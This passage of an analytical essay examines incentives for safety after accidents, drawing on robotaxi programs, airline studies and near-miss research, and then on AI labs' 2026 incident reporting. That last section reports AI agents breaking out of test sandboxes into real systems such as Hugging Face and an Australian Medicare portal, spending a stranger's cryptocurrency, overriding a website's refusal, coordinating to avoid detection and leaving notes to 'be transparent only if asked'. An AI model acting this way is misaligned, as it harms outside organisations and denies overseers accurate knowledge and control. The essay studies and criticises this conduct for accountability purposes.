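Seven cases can't prove any of this. If survival had nothing to do with funding, the two companies with the strongest financial backing would still be the two survivors about one time in 21. The chance of at least one perfect match rises to about 18 per cent if someone tries four unrelated explanations that each single out two companies. Knowing which companies survived also makes it easier to decide that their backing was strong. The seven are all well known, and a small developer that closed quietly after a crash would probably not appear on such a list.

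The cases also cannot show what would have happened to Uber's unit or Cruise without their accidents. If half of all struggling programs closed within three years anyway, and a serious crash raised that proportion to three-quarters, then two out of three closures that followed a crash would have happened without it. These proportions are invented, but the closures of Argo, Starsky and Embark suggest that the proportion closing anyway is not small.

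An executive who understood this might take less care. In the basic model, a $1 billion company spends $69 million on safety and leaves a 5 per cent chance of a ruinous accident. If the company has an even chance of losing its funding whether or not its cars have an accident, an accident costs the owner only $500 million on average. The owner's best choice is then to spend about $35 million on safety, which doubles the chance of an accident to 10 per cent.

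## What accidents and money troubles did to safety in other industries

Seven vehicle programs are too few to show whether companies usually take more risks when money is short, or how much a crash costs them. Airlines provide better evidence because American officials have collected their accident records and financial accounts for decades. Studies of rocket launches, drug makers and NASA staff also suggest how long people stay careful after an accident, and how they react when they avoid one only by luck.

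### When an airline makes less money

An airline can save money this year by training its pilots less or servicing its planes less often, and it may not have a crash until much later, if at all. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether airlines had more accidents after less profitable years, using data on 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. The average airline had 1.3 accidents a year, counting any event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged the aircraft.

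Rose compared these accidents with the airline's operating margin in the previous year, meaning the share of its revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. She used the earlier year because a crash can itself reduce profits in the year when it happens. In simplified form, her model was

expected accidents = D · e^(a + bM)

Here D is the number of flights, M is last year's margin, and a covers everything else she allowed for, such as flight length, the airline's experience and general improvements in technology. She estimated b at −0.97. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, would therefore have about 7 per cent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42. The effect is modest, and chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 7 per cent of the time.

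The estimated effect became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. This makes it less likely that the effect arose because some airlines had managers who were good at both profits and safety.

Among smaller airlines, those with fewer than 75,000 flights a year, a profit margin five percentage points lower meant about 11 to 15 per cent more accidents the following year. Among the largest, profits had no clear effect. Accidents are so rare that this difference between smaller and larger airlines could be due to chance, but Rose found a much clearer difference in records of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Those records are less reliable, because a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one. Rose pointed out that if struggling airlines under-reported, the effect of low profits would be stronger than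 her figures suggest.

She thought large airlines might find it easier to borrow in a bad year, or that regulators might watch them more closely. But she could not tell why the smaller ones became less safe. If they had run out of cash, a bigger penalty for crashing would not have helped, because they could not have paid for more safety. If their owners were taking risks because they had little left to lose, making a parent company pay for accidents might have helped a great deal.

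Debt might affect safety, since the owners of a heavily indebted company have less of their own money at stake. Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997) examined how airlines' financial structure was related to their safety in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*. They complained that economists had published many theories about such incentives but had no strong measure of their effects. Rose's figures on debt were inconclusive. Medium-sized airlines that could easily cover their interest payments reported fewer incidents, but small airlines that could do so reported more.

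A later study by the management researcher Peter Madsen, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, covered 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. It found that airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse financially than in the recent past. For every 10 per cent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7 per cent less likely.

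One explanation is that managers cut corners when doing so could be enough to hit a target. A manager who is $1 million short can close the gap by postponing some maintenance, while one who is $100 million short cannot. Uber's managers faced a similar temptation when they were trying to increase their test mileage and impress a new chief executive. Both Madsen's and Rose's studies suggest that financial pressure affects safety, but they disagree about when that pressure is worst. Rose would expect an airline to be more dangerous after a terrible year, while Madsen's result suggests the pressure is worst when a target is just out of reach.

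Other influences on safety can easily outweigh profits. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of research on airline safety, reported that the accident rate was 54 per cent lower in the ten years after the government stopped controlling fares in 1978 than in the ten years before. Critics had feared that competition would force airlines to neglect safety. One study in the review found that airlines left jet engines longer between workshop visits without making the engines more likely to shut down. A company that spends less on maintenance may therefore be neglecting safety, or may only have stopped doing work that achieved nothing.

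Rules seem to have helped where companies had been doing too little. In the late 1970s, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened its requirements for small commuter airlines, including rules on pilot qualifications and aircraft maintenance. Passenger deaths per million boardings then fell by more than half, mostly because there were fewer fatal accidents involving equipment failure, pilot error or weather. Flying was becoming safer anyway, so the rules may not explain the whole drop. But they applied to airlines in both good and bad financial years.

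### What a crash costs an airline

Fatal crashes can also show how severely investors and customers punish a company. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) studied share prices after fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) separated crashes that involved pilot error from those where the airline was not at fault. The table shows both papers' results as Rose summarised them, along with those for McDonnell Douglas, which made the DC-10 airliner that crashed in Chicago in 1979 and killed 273 people.

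| Event | Fall in the company's share value |
|---|---|
| 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board | 1.3% on the first trading day, 1.5% over two days |
| 34 crashes involving pilot error | 1.6% on the first day, 2.3% over two days |
| 22 crashes in which the airline was not at fault | About half as much, with a wide margin of error |
| The DC-10 crash, for the manufacturer | About 10% in four days, and another 10% when the FAA grounded the aircraft |

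Airlines in Borenstein and Zimmerman's study lost an average of $12 million per crash in 1990 prices, or roughly $30 million today. If a crash killed 50 people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the harm would be $500 million, about 17 times the airline's average loss. Airlines lose so little partly because their insurers pay most of the direct costs.

Insurers recover some of this money by raising premiums. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that over the five years after a crash it was to blame for, an airline paid extra liability premiums equal to about 90 per cent of its previous annual bill. Together with higher premiums for insuring the aircraft, these extra payments explained between a third and a half of the fall in the airline's share value. Most of the rest presumably came from investors' fear that the airline would lose passengers.

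Passengers did not stay away for long after crashes. Borenstein and Zimmerman found almost no effect on demand before 1978. In 13 later crashes, the airline lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic, mostly within two months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they imply an average revenue loss of more than $100 million, which is hard to reconcile with the much smaller fall in share prices. After another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about one in three passengers booking in the next two weeks avoided the aircraft. Within eight weeks, bookings were back within 10 per cent of their earlier level.

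Airline passengers are customers with an obvious personal interest in safety, so a company that harmed a third party would probably lose a smaller share of its value than these airlines did. Even the airlines' losses would be too small to encourage any safety spending in the basic model. An airline worth $10 billion that expected to lose 1.5 per cent of its value would have only $150 million at stake, less than the $250 million at which spending begins. Airlines clearly spend money on safety, so federal rules and other pressures must account for much of that spending. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, also doubted that share prices gave airlines a direct reason to be safer. They thought prices fell because investors treated airline shares as short-term investments.

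However, Rose explained that a small penalty does not prove reputation is useless. Passengers know flying can never be perfectly safe, so if they trust an airline to take proper care, they may treat one crash as bad luck and keep flying with it. They might still abandon an airline if they learned it had been cheating on maintenance, and that risk might deter every airline from cheating. But a small reaction could also mean that passengers know little about safety and soon forget, and studies of typical crashes can't distinguish between these explanations.

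Mitchell and Maloney's work supports the first explanation, because they concluded that investors punished only airlines that were at fault. If so, an airline could protect its value by training its pilots well, as people who think fear makes companies safer would expect. But Rose pointed out that the difference between the two groups of crashes could have been due to chance. A penalty based on fault also gives a company a reason to dispute blame, as Cruise's staff did when they focused on the Nissan.

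The DC-10 crash suggests that a company's losses after an accident depend on both who is at fault and how regulators respond. When the FAA grounded every DC-10, shares of American Airlines, which had operated the crashed plane, fell 5.3 per cent. Other airlines that flew DC-10s lost 2.9 per cent, and those without any were unaffected. Rose thought that investors might have been reacting more to the government's orders than to any damage to the manufacturer's reputation. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, then regained at least some of its losses as evidence emerged that poor maintenance had probably caused the crash. Like Cruise, it faced the greatest threat from a regulator that could take its product out of service, but that threat eased when blame shifted away from the company.

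### How long the lesson lasts

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organisations that launch satellites and spacecraft learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. But a failed launch is hard to conceal, as *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010) points out. A lab or hospital that can keep its failures quiet may learn much less from them.

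Studies of this kind also have a problem with their method, which usually estimates the chance of failure from the numbers of past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the method on computer-generated data in which every attempt had the same 1 per cent chance of failing, so past failures had no effect on later attempts. The method still produced strong evidence of learning from failure.

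To see why, suppose a rocket company has two failures, then 80 successful launches, then a third failure. Its count of past failures stays at two during those launches while its count of successes rises, so the third failure comes when the count of successes is highest for that period. The same thing happens before every other failure, so the method makes past successes appear to raise the risk of failure. Because the true risk never changes, past failures have to appear to lower it to offset this.

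The same work examined about 112,000 American liver transplants between 1989 and 2011. By the usual method, hospitals appeared to learn from patients' deaths, but the same method produced an effect twice as large from random data. In a more direct test, after a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient's risk of dying that quickly was about 0.7 percentage points higher, compared with an average risk of 1.1 per cent. Hospitals may still learn from deaths, since one death may reveal little about what went wrong and the next operation may come too soon for anything to change. These findings make Madsen and Desai's result weaker evidence than it first appears, but they do not refute it, because the additional controls in that study may have reduced the problem.

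Even organisations that learn from a disaster may not keep up the effort. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler developed a theory from NASA's loss of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. They proposed that a disaster makes an organisation focus on safety at the expense of efficiency and innovation, but that its attention gradually drifts back to those goals until it makes another serious mistake.

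UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes a study of 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious error between 1997 and 2004. Serious errors included withdrawing a drug for safety reasons and having to add a prominent warning to its label. Afterwards, those companies applied for significantly fewer patents, ran more drug tests and published more articles about new clinical trials. The extra caution then declined. Polidoro, one of the researchers, said that no company in the sample managed to concentrate equally on safety and its other goals.

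These measures track what companies paid attention to, not whether the drugs became safer. A company that has just withdrawn a profitable drug may also apply for fewer patents because it has less money, and regulators may demand some of the extra tests. Still, the pattern resembles Uber's sudden interest in safety after its fatal crash. The researchers blamed forgetting on staff turnover, new executives, reorganisations, pressure from investors and long periods without a serious error. A company that prevents accidents can therefore become less afraid of them and less careful.

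The basic model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an accident leaves the executives of a $10 billion company believing, correctly, that they face a 20 per cent chance of another if they spend nothing on safety. Suppose also that they halve their estimate every two years if nothing goes wrong, although the true danger stays the same.

| Years since the accident | Chance they believe in | Safety spending | Actual chance of an accident |
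|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $184 million | 0.5% |
| 2 | 10% | $150 million | 1% |
| 4 | 5% | $115 million | 2% |
| 6 | 2.5% | $80 million | 4% |

After six years an accident is eight times as likely as it was at first, but the executives still think they have reduced the chance to 0.5 per cent. The company has as much to lose as before, so a larger fine would do little to correct their mistake.

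Companies can also learn too narrow a lesson from an accident. *Driven to Distraction* argues that failures caused by human error attract so much attention that organisations have less for other dangers. They may then have fewer accidents from human error but more from other causes. If Uber's managers had blamed only the distracted operator, they might have installed better cameras to watch their staff and left the software's emergency braking switched off.

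### Escaping by luck

Experiments suggest that near misses, which could keep people alert between accidents, often make them less alert. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, failure or a near miss that only luck had kept from becoming a disaster. Both groups rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and gave a significantly different rating after a failure.

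Further experiments tested whether near misses change what people do. Students made daily operating decisions in a computer simulation, guided by estimates of possible wheel damage, and earned money according to the results. In one experiment, everyone received data on failures, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. That group chose riskier options.

It can be reasonable to feel a little safer after a lucky escape. Suppose an engineer thinks a vehicle is equally likely to have a 5 per cent or a 25 per cent chance of breaking down in each storm, an average of 15 per cent. If it survives one storm, she should lower her estimate to about 14 per cent, and after three storms to about 12 per cent. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people could feel the danger was smaller even while accepting the same figure for the chance of failure as before.

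The students risked only small payments, so the experiments can't show what executives would do with a whole company at stake. But the rating study included NASA staff, which makes its results harder to dismiss as a beginner's mistake. Company leaders who hear about every near miss, as safety experts advise, could become more confident each time because nothing terrible happened.

How people interpret a near miss seems to affect how they respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. People who see the same event as a disaster that almost happened may become more careful. Uber kept its cars on the road after one drove along a pavement, an incident that Robbie Miller treated as a serious warning. Readers of an incident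 report are more likely to see a disaster that almost happened if it explains how close the car came to hitting somebody than if it only records "no injuries".

### How one crash changes every airline

Aviation has a way to learn from accidents that does not depend on each company staying afraid. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes how, after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, agencies spent two years and an estimated $40 million searching the seabed for the wreck. They found that ice had disrupted the speed sensors, the autopilot had disengaged, and the pilots had mistakenly kept the plane in a stall, in which its wings no longer produced enough lift.

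Aviation agencies then required airline pilots around the world to train for stalls at high altitude. Airbus replaced the speed sensors on all its A330 and A340 aircraft, and other manufacturers tested theirs in icy conditions. Even an airline that had never lost a plane therefore had to respond to Air France's crash, regardless of its profits that year or whether its executives were worried.

In the United States, the FAA can issue an order called an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition. The order describes the danger, and every airline covered has to show that it has dealt with the problem. The nuclear industry's inspectors also spread lessons between companies, but they relied on the companies to cooperate.

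Bauranov, a consultant who used to research aviation safety, thinks robotaxi companies need something similar because they keep repeating one another's mistakes. Eight months after Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning and tried to pull over. The barrier caught on the car, and the car pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles before stopping. Both cars moved after a collision when they should have stayed where they were.

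Under his proposal, NHTSA would create a common set of categories for robotaxi incidents, so that investigators could recognise the same problem at different companies. Congress would let the agency order every company to test for a dangerous behaviour found at one of them, correct it by a deadline and prove that it was corrected. Companies would also have to report more than crashes, including emergency braking, failing sensors and occasions when a remote operator took over. Finally, independent investigators would publish analyses of the most significant incidents.

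Robotaxi companies have some advantages over airlines. Their cars record detailed evidence, and engineers can correct the software in a whole fleet without bringing the cars into a workshop. Regulators could also order companies to prevent a specific behavior without telling them how to write their software. After Cruise's accident, for example, NHTSA could have required every developer to prove that its cars would stay still if someone might be trapped underneath.

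A company that paid to discover a hazard would give its competitors the lesson for free. This is a real cost, but accidents on public roads already reveal many hazards, and a competitor that receives an order still has to pay for its own tests and corrections. NHTSA's capacity is a more serious problem. The agency lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, and it would need experts to decide which incidents revealed a danger that other companies shared.

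The proposal might also achieve less with robotaxis than it has in aviation, because Waymo provides more than 95 per cent of American robotaxi rides. Most repeat accidents will probably come from Waymo repeating its own mistakes, as it did when its cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix. Orders to its competitors would not have prevented that, but independent investigators looking into the early incidents might have found that the fix was inadequate before Waymo relied on it.

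## How quickly AI labs found and reported their incidents in 2026

A company can't learn from an incident, or warn the people it affected, until somebody notices it. During 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) repeatedly got into other organisations' computer systems while frontier labs were training or testing them. The agents did little damage, but the labs often took months to notice and sometimes waited weeks before telling anyone. If fear leads labs to hide their failures, it should lengthen the time between noticing an incident and reporting it.

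| Incident | When it happened | When the lab noticed | Whom the lab told, and when | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: fourth test incident | January | August | Affected parties and the public, by 9 September | Collecting records for an outside investigator |
| Anthropic: first three test incidents | From April | 24 July | Affected organisations, from 27 July; the public, 30 July | OpenAI's news about Hugging Face |
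| RubyGems, which researchers attribute to OpenAI's agents | May | Unknown | RubyGems had not heard from OpenAI by September | Outside researchers' report |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From 24 May | Apparently by 21 June | The public, 5 September | Outside researchers' report |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | OpenAI's review of old records |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | The public, October | OpenAI's review of old records |
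| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July | Hugging Face and the public, 21 July | A security alert, after Hugging Face had announced a break-in |
| Anthropic: false police tip | July | Within about two months | Philadelphia police, after about two months | Anthropic's review of its tests and internal use |

### The breach that started the searches

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Agents that should have had no internet access got online and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity, which they linked to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

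Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had the records of what its agents had done. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems when the two security teams made contact.

OpenAI could have known much sooner. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a related system failure in early July did not realise that agents were working together. Staff repaired the system and the tests resumed. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. When OpenAI later ran the current version on the old records, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than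 a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### How Australia heard about Medicare

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct a breach at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. The Australian government has given the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

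According to *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said it had not notified the government earlier because it didn't know about the breach until August. That explains the first 54 days of the delay but not the other 29, when the company's security team had the incident on file.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI took "way too long" and objected to how it had delivered the news. The email went to a generic departmental address, according to the Associated Press's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Services Australia uses that address for security tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that its model had read internal files but presented the matter as a vulnerability in the agency's server. A researcher who finds a weakness in a stranger's website might reasonably report it this way, but a company whose own system has broken in should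 telephone someone in charge.

Australia was responsible for some of the delay. Staff at Services Australia took almost 36 hours to open the email, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived. Australian security agencies had also missed the breach in June. The government set up a taskforce to examine these failures and consider whether anyone had committed a crime (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

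The breach seems to have done little harm. Neither OpenAI nor the government found any sign that the agent had reached patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive". But nobody in Australia could have known that during the 83 days, and officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

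### Incidents that outsiders reported first

OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. They began writing to it on 24 May and left roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A moderator noticed the posts in June and began deleting them. On 21 June, somebody using OpenAI's network in San Francisco started browsing the site as a person would, and the agents' editing stopped the next day. OpenAI did not tell the public until 5 September, the day after a group of researchers published the story.

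A week later, some of the same researchers linked OpenAI's agents to an attack on RubyGems, a site where programmers download code for the Ruby language. RubyGems had announced the attack on 12 May and had to stop accepting new accounts. According to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026), the researchers said the agents had flooded the site with about 2,000 packages and tried to steal access keys, while OpenAI said the agents' tasks were benign. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the company was looking into the findings.

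The evidence for the link is circumstantial but fairly strong. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or their authors' details, and they targeted the same kinds of files as the agents on the wiki. The programmer Simon Willison found the resemblance to the wiki especially convincing. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) was most troubled by the researchers' statement that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible. He wrote that OpenAI either still couldn't find the attack in its own records four months later or had found it and chosen to say nothing.

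A third possibility is that somebody at OpenAI knew, but the news never reached anyone who would have told RubyGems. The same thing happened to the warning in late May and the evidence that contractors collected at Cruise.

After the wiki story, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing misalignment, its term for models acting in ways their developers did not intend. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still leave incidents out.

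*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had listed 19 incidents by 16 October. Most happened in May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later. OpenAI discovered in September that an agent had spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet on 26 June after questioning whether it had permission. In another incident, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request.

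Outsiders kept finding more incidents. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had used websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways, but said it had found no sign that they reached private information. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). Transluce also found suspicious activity on other federal and state sites, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

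### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic found its first incidents because of OpenAI's announcement. It began checking its own security tests on 23 July, two days after the news about Hugging Face, and stopped them all that day. By 24 July it had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April. The test instructions said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

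Anthropic found the incidents on a Friday and contacted the three organisations the following Monday, 27 July. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious incident, Claude had got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data.

The first check covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some that also had internet access. Anthropic found the missed runs in August while assembling records for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged.

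In July another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose website marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic had taken only three days to notify the victims of the first break-ins it found, but it had not been monitoring everything its models did.

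Other labs had similar failures, so the problem was not limited to one lab's methods. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into the systems of three companies. Both labs confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

### Slow to notice or slow to tell

The next table splits each disclosure lag into the time to detect the incident and the time to report it. The reporting time ends when the lab told those affected, except for the wiki, where it ends when OpenAI told the public.

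| Incident | Time to detect | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 2 days |
| Anthropic's earliest case from April | 12 to 16 weeks | 3 days |
| Anthropic's case from January | 6 to 8 months | Less than 6 weeks |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
| German wiki | At most 28 days | At least 76 days |

A lab can't decide to hide an incident until it knows about it. The argument that companies hide failures when outsiders are unlikely to discover them can therefore explain the last column, but not why Anthropic took months to notice its models' break-ins.

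The contrast between Hugging Face and the wiki fits the argument uncomfortably well. Hugging Face was already investigating the attack and had disclosed it publicly, so somebody would probably have traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after making the connection. Hardly anyone visited the wiki, and OpenAI stayed silent about it for 11 weeks.

OpenAI gave a different reason. It said it had treated Hugging Face as a security incident, which it had a procedure for disclosing, and the wiki as a research matter, which it usually describes in technical publications. This is believable because OpenAI had already published research on similar behaviour by its agents. Some of the agents had also posted under names such as "OpenAIResearcher", so OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep the episode hidden. But the classification was convenient for OpenAI, and in making it OpenAI overlooked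 the moderator, who had to delete the posts however they were classified.

OpenAI's 29-day delay in telling Australia is harder to excuse. The company was sorting through an enormous number of records and may not have known at first how serious each case was. It also published its long account of the Hugging Face breach on 26 August, two weeks after recording the Medicare incident, and that work probably occupied many of the same people. Anthropic contacted its victims over a weekend, though it had fewer cases to sort. OpenAI emailed Australia five days after admitting to the wiki episode, so embarrassment may have sped up the disclosure, although the order of events can't prove that.

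OpenAI also limited what outsiders could examine. Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. That left out the warning in late May, when OpenAI could most easily have prevented the breach. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that the company might have restricted the audit and understated how far the agents' activity had spread (*Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). Anthropic's agreement with METR, by contrast, lets investigators see records from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who may share confidential information.

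OpenAI has, however, published much that nobody else was about to expose. Outsiders could hardly have discovered that one of its models left notes telling later versions to "be transparent only if asked". OpenAI also made itself look worse by disclosing that its own staff had seen warning signs in May. There is no sign that it avoided monitoring for fear of creating evidence, the behaviour Arlen and Kraakman described. It was monitoring many of its most important training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used, but had not extended the checks to the tests where it had deliberately reduced the models' other safeguards. Uber similarly filmed its drivers but seldom watched the recordings.

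Weak monitoring explains most of the delay, although some of the wait between finding and reporting looks self-serving. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach and another 29 to report it to Australia, 83 days in all. Reporting it within three days, as Anthropic did with its first cases, would have cut the total to 57 days, while finding it within eight, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face, would have cut it to 37.

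Fear of ruin also does not seem to have been the main reason for the silence, since these incidents did little harm to the labs' standing with investors and customers. OpenAI's staff may have worried about embarrassment, as Cruise's did, but nothing they have disclosed suggests they thought a defaced wiki could ruin the company.

Fast disclosure can also lead a company to publish wrong conclusions. On 30 July Anthropic described its break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with its models' behaviour, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement six weeks later, after its researchers reran the models with parts of the records altered and concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded plentiful evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic said it had drawn too strong a conclusion partly because it wanted to publish quickly.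 The mistake made the company look better, as Cruise's early mistakes had, but Anthropic looked for it and corrected it in public. A prompt report with a later correction is still much more useful to a victim than an accurate one that arrives after three months.

### Incidents that nobody has counted

The published lists contain only incidents that a lab found and chose to disclose or that an outsider noticed, so they can't show what share of incidents labs hide.

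Researchers could estimate the number of missing incidents if two groups searched independently. As an invented example, suppose a lab's own review finds 20 incidents, outside researchers find 10, and five appear on both lists. The lab found half of the outsiders' incidents, so it has probably found about half of all incidents, which would make the total about 40. The two lists together contain 25, so about 15 would still be missing. A real estimate would probably be too low, because incidents that leave traces on public websites are easier for both groups to find, while neither may ever see one that left no trace.

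The lists are also a poor way to compare labs. OpenAI's 19 incidents include invented figures and notes that agents left for themselves, whereas Anthropic's four test incidents were all break-ins. A lab that searches harder will find more incidents, just as a carmaker that looks harder for crashes will report more of them.

Most of OpenAI's listed incidents happened in May or June, but that doesn't necessarily mean its agents behaved better afterwards. If the company takes two or three months to find an incident, by mid-October it would not yet have found many of those from August and September. OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all such work. These changes should reduce both the number of incidents and the time it takes to detect them, though only later lists could confirm this.

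Nearly all of these discoveries began with somebody outside the lab. Hugging Face noticed its own break-in, and the news led Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic found its fourth case while preparing to show its records to METR. Independent researchers exposed the wiki and RubyGems incidents. OpenAI has not said that the Hugging Face break-in prompted the review that uncovered the Medicare breach, but Forlini thought it might have. If Hugging Face had been as slow to notice as Services Australia, many of the incidents in the table might still be undiscovered.

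### What the law requires labs to report

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies with the most capable general models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which are:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
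- serious harm to property or the environment

Retrieving health statistics and file names would probably not meet this definition, even if the portal had belonged to an EU country. The Hugging Face breach comes closer, but someone would have to argue that it seriously harmed property. The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. A lab could argue that this exempts it from reporting what an internal test model did. Internal models carried out the Medicare breach and most of the Hugging Face attack.

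The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which labs can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific, giving them five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach and between two and 15 days for other serious incidents. The time runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. If a five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, 24 days before it did, but the limit would not have shortened the 54 days before that.

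California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

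One of SB 53's reporting rules applies even if no one is injured. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach might qualify, since Blumenthal's letter describes agents coordinating to avoid detection. The Medicare breach almost certainly would not, and neither would Anthropic's break-ins, in which the company found no attempt at concealment.

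California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth more than $1 trillion. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion at the rate Anthropic was earning in the third quarter of 2026.

Neither law requires the lab to tell the victim. A report to an office in Brussels or Sacramento would not necessarily have reached Services Australia, which needed to know its portal was insecure, or RubyGems, which had a live attack to deal with. Data-protection laws often require notifying regulators or the people affected when somebody obtains personal information, but the agent in the Medicare case does not seem to have obtained any.

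### Proposals to cover near misses

Most of the incidents of 2026 were near misses, so a law that requires reports only after deaths or a billion dollars of damage will miss the cases regulators could learn from with the least harm done. The simplest change would be to require labs to report whenever a model gets into somebody else's system without permission, even if it does little harm. That would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents and all four of Anthropic's test incidents. It might not cover the wiki incident, because anybody could edit the wiki, so the rule would also need to cover models that misuse public websites on a large scale.

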